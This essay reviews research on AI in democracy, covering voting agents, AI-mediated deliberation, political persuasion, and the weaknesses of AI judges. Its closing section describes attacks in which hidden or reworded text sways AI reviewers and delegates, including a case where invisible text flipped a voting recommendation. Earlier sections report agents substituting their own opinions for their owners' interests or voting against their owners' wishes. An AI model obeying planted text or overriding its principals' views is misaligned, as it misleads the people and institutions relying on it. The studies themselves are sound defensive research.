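An agent that gets one vote in seven wrong may do little harm to an election if its mistakes cancel out across voters. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested whether such mistakes cancel out. They used survey data from 10,912 Americans who had reported how they voted in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Llama model each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and had the models predict the person's vote. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time. Because the models were given each voter's ideology, a rule that assigned liberals to Biden and conservatives to Trump would presumably have done well too.

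Claude's overall total for the Democrats was also close, at 3.1 points from the real one. But Claude put men's support for the Democrats 10.6 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high, and in all three elections it made the gap between men and women about three times as wide as it really was. Both models also understated Democratic support among voters with little education. Asking Claude for a person's vote five times and taking the majority answer corrected almost none of these systematic errors, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters.

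An instruction to avoid under-representing racial groups backfired. Claude had overestimated Democratic support among Native American voters in 2020 by about 12 points, and the instruction raised the error to 26 points, although the sample contained only 89 such voters. Withholding each voter's gender worked better. It cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42% and barely changed its accuracy. Withholding race, however, raised the average error for racial groups by about 40%. A designer therefore can't assume that giving an agent more or less information about its owner will make it fairer.

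Errors can also favour a party. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They told Google's Gemini 3 Flash where each person stood on taxes, immigration and climate change, on a scale from 1 to 11, and how much each issue mattered to them, from 1 to 5. Gemini then recommended a party. For comparison, they used a formula like those behind popular voting-advice websites, with the parties' positions taken from a survey of experts:

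Distance from a party = sum over the issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|

The formula recommends the party with the smallest distance, and Gemini chose the same party for 68% of voters. For just over half, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The gain was largest for people with little education or interest in politics, who also use voting-advice websites least. This is good evidence that a chatbot could help some people find a party that agrees with them on three issues, though voters have many other reasons for their choice.

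The formula still did better than Gemini, as it was bound to, because the study measured the quality of advice by the same distance the formula uses. But anyone can check the formula by hand, whereas nobody can fully explain why Gemini departs from it. Gemini told 29% of voters to choose the far-right AfD. The formula recommended the party to about 19%, and 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of its mistakes sent people to the wrong party on the right side of politics.

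*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment in which Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked AI models to advise 36,300 invented voters during the last week of Japan's 2026 snap election. Changing a voter's position on a single policy moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 7 points at most, as one would want from an adviser. But the models overwhelmingly sent left-leaning voters to the far-left Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of seats in the lower house. Although the party's size does not make it a bad choice, several other parties had similar positions on the issues tested, so matching voters to policies should have spread the recommendations among them.

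Hall suspects that the models' sources explain the recommendations. The party publishes a daily newspaper that is free online, while many national newspapers block AI companies from collecting their articles. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most, and they often classified it as independent journalism. Citations alone can't prove that this caused the recommendations. Still, a general bias to the left or right would not explain the results in both countries. Atkinson and Saproza also suggest that Gemini may have processed more text about the AfD than about smaller parties. If the amount of available text is the cause, parties can attract AI recommendations by publishing more, and Hall expects them to try. He wants AI advisers to accept a voter's priorities but check candidates' promises against their records.

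### Wishes and interests

An agent that predicts its owner's vote exactly could still assess that vote as a mistake, and would then have to either cast it or override it. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a delegate and one who uses independent judgement a trustee. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would betray them.

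Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with varied backgrounds. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for that person in the short and long term, and a formula combined the estimates:

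Value of a vote = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

Suppose a model estimates that supporting a carbon tax is worth 30 to a delivery driver in the short term and 80 in the long term, while opposing it is worth 60 and 50. Opposing scores higher, 58 to 40, if α is 0.8, but supporting scores higher, 70 to 52, if α is 0.2. The formula leaves out the driver's opinion of the tax. The model supplies all four numbers, so any bias it has about the policy can affect the result.

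The experiment suggests that it does. The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On contested subjects such as immigration and healthcare, votes cast for people's long-term interests moved towards that opinion:

| Invented voters | Delegate's votes that matched the model's opinion | Trustee's votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
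| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. A Republican owner who told an agent to look after their long-term interests, perhaps hoping it would vote more wisely, would let the model decide many of their votes.

In defence of trustees, the paper reports that they also moved towards expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change. Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all five, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were deferring to the experts or to the model. A better test would use questions on which a model disagrees with the experts. It would also use real people, because an invented voter can't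 say whether a vote served their interests. The larger models generally changed their votes more between the two roles than the smaller ones did, so there is little reason to expect greater ability alone to remove the problem.

### Bargaining and deliberation

Most of these studies count every vote equally, even though some matter more to the owner than others. If one of ten votes matters to the owner ten times as much as each of the others, an agent that gets only that vote wrong is 90% accurate but loses more than half of what the owner cared about. Legislators handle such differences by giving way on issues that matter less to them in return for support on issues that matter more.

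Hall's class tried this a week after the first exercise. Each agent entered a simulated legislature with 100 tokens and voted on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Agents could make speeches and pay one another to change votes, and the software enforced any deal they accepted. The students could read their own agent's reasoning but couldn't intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, which he said was what he would have wanted. Another voted against its student's wishes on all three and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student. Many agents paid others that already agreed with them, which wastes tokens under any voting rule.

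This was a single run with worthless tokens, and the agents had learned their students' opinions but not how strongly the students held them. Hall accepts that the design may have produced much of the behaviour. In an earlier simulation of his, agents that could write their own constitution expanded it from under 200 words to almost 10,000 in twelve sessions and spent most of their debates on procedure. He contrasts this with a market that Anthropic ran for 69 employees, whose agents made 186 deals for real goods worth about $4,000 in total. The employees were generally satisfied. But Hall cites research in which people with weaker agents got worse terms and often didn't notice, so satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent bargained well.

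Agents could also represent people whose opinions are already on record. In the second part of his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss members of parliament from their speeches, votes and documents between 2003 and 2023. Agents from the same party then discussed twelve legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal opinions than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. Official communications are fairly easy to beat on this measure, because a party usually issues them to present a united position. But the experiment does show a use for agents that doesn't require guessing a private citizen's views.

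*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a test with ordinary users, a public website called Habermolt that had by then hosted 140 deliberations involving 159 agents. Each agent interviews its owner and keeps notes. Whenever it judges the notes sufficient, it joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion on the owner's behalf and ranks statements that agents have proposed as a consensus.

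Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with an average similarity score of 0.745 compared with 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that owners ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. This fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies make similar errors, and suggests that the models' habits were displacing the owners' views. However, only 33 of the opinions compared followed interviews, and similar people may simply agree. The researchers also did not check the opinions against what the owners would have written themselves.

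The agents' favourite statements also tended to be vague. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement and used two language models as judges. Habermolt's method gave the statements that best represented the agents, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents less well. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys compare their process to a popularity contest, which bland statements win because nobody objects to them. They add that someone could distort the result by entering several agents or giving one an exaggerated opinion.

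### Asking the owner and correcting the agent

A personal governance agent of the kind Buterin proposes would avoid some of these errors by asking its owner about votes it is unsure of. Suppose an agent would get 75 of 100 votes right. If it can identify 30 on which it is only guessing, and would get 15 of those right, then it gets 60 of the remaining 70 right, or 86%. Habermolt gives some reason to doubt that agents can tell when they are guessing, because its agents joined only the discussions for which they judged their notes sufficient, and still produced those 36 identical openings. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help identify its errors either, because it can make the same mistake each time, as Claude did about American voters. The studies of accuracy described here made the agent answer every question, so they don't measure how much asking the owner would improve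 accuracy, or whether agents would ask at the right time.

An agent could also sway a person's opinion by the way it asks about it. Low and Duys give the example of a parent deciding whether to ban social media for children under 15. Asking about children's mental health nudges the parent towards a ban, while asking about the state's power over teenagers nudges them away from one. An agent that recorded either answer could later predict the parent's recorded opinion perfectly, because its question had helped to create that opinion.

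People also change their minds, so an agent needs corrections. Habermolt let owners edit anything their agents had said, and sent them a weekly email about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 revised one. The others may have been content, but Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when nothing depends on the outcome. When an owner did correct an agent, the website could not distinguish a misunderstanding from a change of mind, and opinions already submitted elsewhere stayed as they were. The busier an agent is, the more old statements its owner has to find and fix. Low and Duys also acknowledge that predicting what someone wants is very different from having their permission to act.

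### Voting for shareholders

Such agents are likely to spread to shareholder votes, because investors face thousands of proposals and mostly ignore them. Many people own shares through a fund, whose managers vote on their behalf. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose among ready-made voting policies, only 2% of those eligible did so. The paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns their views from questions and interviews. The representative would estimate the probability that its investor supports a proposal, and the fund would add up the estimates, weighted by each person's investment.

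The paper leaves open whether to round each investor's probability of support to a yes or no before adding up the votes, and this can change the outcome. Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and their agents estimate a 45%, 90% and 80% chance, respectively, that they support a motion. Weighted by ownership, support is 63%. If the fund rounds first, the largest investor counts as a no, and support falls to 45%. The paper only proposes the system and reports no trial, though it suggests collecting investors' real votes to check the predictions.

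Large investors have so far adopted something different. In January 2026, The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reported that JPMorgan's asset-management unit would use an internal AI system called Proxy IQ to help it vote at more than 3,000 company meetings. The system replaces proxy advisers, which are firms that advise investors on how to vote. Two such firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, hold over 90% of the market. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), speaking as an official of the US financial regulator, complained that proxy advisers can influence company policy without buying any shares.

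Reports suggest that JPMorgan's tool, Proxy IQ, has a more modest role than Hall's description of AI voting for $7 trillion in assets. An internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) says that the tool collects and analyses data, and *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says that it gives recommendations to portfolio managers. On the scale of authority, that is AI-assisted voting as long as managers really decide. Proxy IQ also serves the bank's judgement of what is good for its clients, and there is no sign that it learns what each client wants. It could make JPMorgan less dependent on two advisers without giving small investors any more say.

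To see how such a system might work, Hall gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of ISS's principles and 35 real shareholder proposals. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he reports that the model's choices matched ISS's on more than 90% of them, though small changes to his instructions noticeably altered the result. Always voting against proposals might have come close to that score. According to The Daily Upside, ISS supported only 15% of environmental proposals in 2025, so this rule would have matched its advice on the other 85%. Hall's proposals covered other subjects and years, so the rule could have scored quite differently on them.

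Hall also built a delegate for himself, using Claude Opus 4.5 and a summary of his views on how companies should be run. He tested it on one difficult case, a proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI business. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. He then added text, invisible to people, that falsely claimed wide support from large investors and advisers, and the delegate recommended voting yes. He says that advanced models often, but not always, notice such hidden text. The imitation of ISS was harder to mislead, but it reversed its advice on a proposal about diversity at Disney after he added a visible section saying that major investors considered the subject a priority.

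A test on old proposals would have missed both failures, because their writers were trying to persuade human readers. Once many shareholders use agents, campaigners can test their wording on the same models beforehand, as bidders for a city contract could. Hall recommends that an agent ignore claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what it would make the company do. He also wants software to warn users when a small change of wording reverses a recommendation. An agent could run that check on every proposal and leave the vote to its owner whenever the answer changed.

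## Experiments and public trials with AI that helps groups deliberate

AI can also help people work out what they think before they vote. It can draft a statement that a divided group might accept, draw out what quiet members know, or show thousands of residents where they agree. The systems in these trials leave the opinions and the final decision to people, unlike Habermolt, whose agents deliberated in their owners' place.

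### The Habermas Machine

The best-known of these systems comes from Google DeepMind. Its developers named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement. As Tessler, Bakker and colleagues explain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), it acts as a go-between for about five people who never talk to one another directly:

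1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the most successful drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
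5. Members criticise the winning statement in private. The system writes new versions that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.

The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the machine. Which draft wins depends on the voting rule. Suppose four members would rate draft A at 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate draft B at 5. Draft A wins if the ratings are averaged, and it also wins an election, since four of the five prefer it. Draft B wins if only the lowest rating for each draft counts. The developers tried both kinds of rating rule in an earlier version of the system, then switched to rankings, which give people less reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

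The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, though participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

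The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the machine, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to have increased agreement, but it may not have to come from AI, because groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

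The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions got 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts, though their test could have missed a modest effect. The assembly heard no expert witnesses and the machine cannot check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false.

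### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's training data, target and voting rule all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for. He and Oleart also warn that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

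Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with everything in it. This is a good answer if the statement is used to start a debate, but a weaker one if a council treats it as permission to act, because 56% of people preferring one wording to another does not mean that 56% support a policy.

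Developers can also write the goal into a system's instructions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a model instructed to write consensus statements that respect the majority's decision. The model labels each opinion as for, against or unclear, and if more than half are in favour, the statement must be in favour. If a group split three to two in favour of building a bridge, the consensus statement would have to support building it despite the disagreement.

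### AI in live discussions

People using the Habermas Machine never meet, so they can't question one another. Newer experiments put AI into group chats. The AI seems to help most when each member knows something the others don't, like the residents who each knew only one drawback of the bridge site.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person saw six facts about each candidate, two of which nobody else could see, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 read the chat without being told which candidate was best. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or make the case for a neglected candidate. After each message, it scored how helpful each option would be from 0 to 100, and stepped in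 only if one scored above 70.

All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI and 32.6% of those without. Whether the AI wrote to members privately or to the whole group made no difference to accuracy, but groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Some of the improvement may be due to more agreement rather than better judgement, because only a unanimous vote counted as correct and groups with AI were more often unanimous. The task also had a right answer, whereas a dispute about whether to build a bridge or a hospital may not have one.

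An AI facilitator can change a group's decision without increasing agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among charities. AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because groups agreed so much without it. But two styles of facilitator reduced the average share given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Judging from the transcripts, this may be because the AI's summaries often repeated an unusual proposal, which made it seem more important. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs another test.

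Participants preferred the discussions with AI, and many said that it made the discussions more inclusive, but people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed both the lack of improvement and the change in where the money went. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such systems and recommends that developers test the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction.

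Groups can also use AI before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss policies such as police use of facial recognition. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions scored higher for reasoning and respect than those of people who had watched an irrelevant video or answered similar questions without AI. The effect was modest. A group prepared by the chatbot would outscore a group that had watched the video about 59% of the time. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, though the researchers checked its scores against another model and human reviewers.

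Some participants used the chatbot only before the group discussion, so it could not steer that discussion. But they tended to change their opinions while alone with it, whereas the other participants tended to do so after talking to one another. Even a chatbot that only asks questions may therefore influence a group's decision before the group meets.

### How Polis finds agreement

The Habermas Machine's developers think it could serve hundreds of people at once. Low and colleagues point out that AI would save the mediator's time but not the participants', who would still have to read, write and return as the discussion developed. Taking part in Polis, the online tool that Buterin takes as a model for public conversations, requires less effort. People submit short statements and click agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, so they have less opportunity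 to quarrel but also less opportunity to explain their views.

Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the differences between rows, to place each person on a map near people who vote similarly. Finally, it divides the map into groups. It uses only the votes, not anyone's age, party or address.

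To find statements with broad support, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. Suppose it has found one group of 900 people and another of 100:

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the bridge beside the school | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Keep lorries off the school's street | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

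An ordinary vote would put the bridge first, but Polis puts the lorries first because both groups want them kept away. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this group-informed consensus. It protects minorities, but a hundred campaigners who vote alike may form their own group and push any statement they dislike down the ranking. Organisers also influence the result, since they choose the question and usually write the first statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, treats the organiser, the software's developer and the participants as joint authors of the result.

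Polis does not need a language model, but a large consultation may produce thousands of statements, and somebody has to read them and write a report. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes how language models can summarise the statements and explain how the groups differ.

### What happened in public consultations

Taiwan has used Polis longest, through a consultation process called vTaiwan. In 2015, supporters and opponents of the taxi company Uber found points they agreed on, and the government later adopted rules that let app-based taxi services operate with licensed drivers. Officials had to settle the dispute with or without the consultation, so it is hard to know how much it changed their decision. vTaiwan has since been used to discuss the regulation of AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis found five groups of opinion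 on the subject, and that organisers then held a workshop on the statements that divided people most. The study measured whether opinions moved closer together, not whether the law changed.

The largest American example comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes, about 131 each, over 33 days on what the area should be like in 2050. Residents also contributed about 4,000 ideas, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), and a Google tool called Sensemaker organised the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Participants strongly supported arts venues, better roads and more public transport.

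About a tenth of Bowling Green's residents took part in the consultation. Doug Gorman, the county's senior elected official, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting on a controversial subject might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Planners drew on the votes and later discussions among community leaders to write long-term plans for the area. The consultation influenced what officials considered, but the county might have chosen the same projects anyway, since many towns want better roads.

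California opened an online forum called Engaged California after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, so that people affected could discuss the recovery. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes it as infrastructure for large-scale online deliberation. The forum may prove useful, but its existence is not evidence that it changed the state's decisions about rebuilding.

The software engineer Takahiro Anno used a method he calls "broad listening" when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. AI sorted large numbers of public comments into themes, and he revised his manifesto in response. He lost, but in 2025 he entered Japan's national parliament as leader of a new party, Team Mirai. The effect is easier to trace than in Bowling Green, because anyone can compare versions of the manifesto. But a candidate can choose which suggestions to accept, and revising a manifesto does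 not change the law.

### Chatbots that persuade

The abilities that let a language model explain each side's view can also help it change people's minds. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than ten points, perhaps because people started with weaker views on it.

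*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in the UK. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Special training raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about six points to nine, which matched a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI will therefore be available to local campaigners as well as to governments and large companies.

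AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared it with 56 leading competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

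This suggests that organisers could reduce a mediator's influence by limiting how much it writes. The chatbot that prepared people for discussion had to keep its replies to two or three sentences. But brevity is not enough. In the charity experiment, the facilitator that caused the larger shift wrote only about 120 words per discussion, slightly fewer than the three participants combined. It may have steered them through its choice of what to repeat, which a word limit does not control.

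In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The study found no link between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. A consultation that checks only whether its AI mediator has shifted opinions could therefore miss an effect on behaviour.

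Some of AI's influence on people's views may be welcome. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, with effects that lasted a month. In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots that argued against people's views also made those views less polarised. But someone still has to decide which views a chatbot should argue against. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that AI should change people's views in much the way a deliberative poll does, where ordinary citizens study balanced information and discuss it. Auditors could check AI against this standard, but only on issues where somebody has held such a poll.

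Vargiu and Nai caution that these are controlled experiments, and that in a real campaign people meet many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot. People in a public consultation have less protection because they may all use the same mediator, with no competing system to counter its summaries if they favour one side.

### Lost views, missing people and ignored results

A summary can be biased without anyone intending it, because uncommon opinions are easy to leave out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing people's lives. The summaries were worse at representing participants who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 when participants were divided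 at random. Even a small gap matters if it always affects the same people, though these scores came from a model that agreed only moderately with human judges.

The summaries also neglected people with unusual reasons. Few of these people thought of themselves as a minority, so asking participants whether they hold a minority view would not be enough to protect them. The Habermas Machine addresses this problem by letting people criticise the draft, which is practical for five people but hard for 8,000. A city could instead publish every statement beside the summary and invite a random sample of residents to report what was missing. It could also compare summaries from several models, though models often make the same mistakes. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, values AI for explaining one community's ideas to another in terms it understands, but fears that a few similar models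 will make everyone think more alike.

A summary of a consultation covers only the people who took part. Suppose a town is evenly divided over a stadium, and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to join the consultation. Two-thirds of participants will be in favour, whether 800 people take part or 8,000. Bowling Green tried to reach a wider public through more than 100 community partners, according to the National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* (2026). We the People, a national project, went further and selected about 2,500 participants at random from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*.

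Random selection helps make a group representative, but the people selected can still decline. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it. If people who distrust AI stay away, the participants will be unusually comfortable with it, a serious problem when the subject is AI. Organisers could offer a version without AI and check whether it reaches different conclusions.

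Officials can also ignore a representative result. Among Lukensmeyer's cases, deliberation is most clearly linked to a decision in Fort Collins, Colorado, where a randomly chosen citizens' assembly made recommendations and voters then endorsed them. The rules of the process created that link, and a city could add the same rules to a consultation that uses AI. Making the AI's summary binding would be riskier, because whoever controlled the AI mediator could then influence the law directly. A council could instead promise beforehand to hold a recorded vote on every statement that all the groups support, and to explain each rejection.

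## Tests of AI systems that decide alone and of the people who check them

If a city made an AI's verdict binding, people who wanted money or permits would try to influence the AI, and the city would depend on how the AI behaved when nobody intervened. Researchers have tested both risks and the usual safeguard of having an official approve each decision.

### How often planted text works

Scientific peer review is probably the closest equivalent to a grant fund that uses AI. Authors badly want a good verdict, many reviewers use language models, and some authors have cheated. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers posted online in July 2025 that contained concealed instructions to AI reviewers. These authors could say they were setting a trap for reviewers who improperly relied on AI, but they consistently requested favourable treatment.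 The search used a few obvious phrases, so it probably missed other cases.

Whether such text works depends heavily on the model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on AI judges, reports that attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time against older open models and 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a small open model reviewing papers gave the verdict an attacker wanted 3% of the time without planted text and every time with it.

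The security company Gray Swan has organised much of the testing of newer models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covers a public competition that Gray Swan held in spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the first results of a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

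| Test | How often planted text worked |
|---|---|
| Competition in spring 2025, 22 models | 27.1% of attempts on average |
| Competition published in March 2026, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Tracker in December 2026 | 2.3% to 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, depending on the model |

The best models have clearly become much harder to fool, although these rates aren't strictly comparable. The second competition generally counted an attack as successful only if the model also hid it from its user. It also let attackers see the conversation and know exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

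A model's capability is a poor guide to its security. In the second competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more capable models and also the most vulnerable. In the tracker, Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the most resistant. One of Nvidia's open models had the worst result, and open models were generally less resistant. This matters because governments often have good reasons to choose open models. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Colorado's unemployment office that had to use open models because the agencies required claimants' data to stay on computers that the office controlled.

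Even 2.3% may be too high for a large contract, because applicants can practise privately. If each of the 15 attempts had the same chance of success, that rate would mean about one success in 650 attempts. But some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others, so an attacker's chances would depend on what the city asked the model to do.

Paperwork may be one of the easier places to plant text that manipulates a language model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested language models on industrial and administrative documents, and the planted text succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The rate was 59.0% for sorting goods into customs categories and 62.8% for procurement. Attempts to make the model falsify information worked best, with a 74% success rate in procurement, while attempts to override its instructions worked less often. This is a problem for a city because a false delivery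 date in a table is harder to notice than a model that has stopped doing its job.

Using several models helps, which is consistent with Buterin's preference for competing systems. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 39% of the time against committees of three different models, 27% against five and 19% against seven. An applicant who keeps trying could still get through a committee of seven. The thesis also reports that attacks designed for one open model worked on a different one 50% to 63% of the time, so the members of a committee of open models would share many weaknesses.

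### Gaining points by rewording

A grant fund that bans hidden instructions and searches for them could still hardly ban applicants from improving their prose. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite only the abstracts of 80 papers that conferences had rejected. The abstracts made up about 3.5% of the text. The program repeatedly tried several versions and kept whichever an AI reviewer scored highest, which took about five minutes and cost $1 for a ten-page paper.

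Scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. Among these, the average gain on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Chance explains some of these increases, but not most of them. The researchers tried three styles of rewriting on each paper, and three tests with a 5% false-positive rate can produce at least one false positive up to 14% of the time. Rewritten abstracts also tended to raise scores from models other than the one used to write them, so an applicant does not need to know which model a fund uses.

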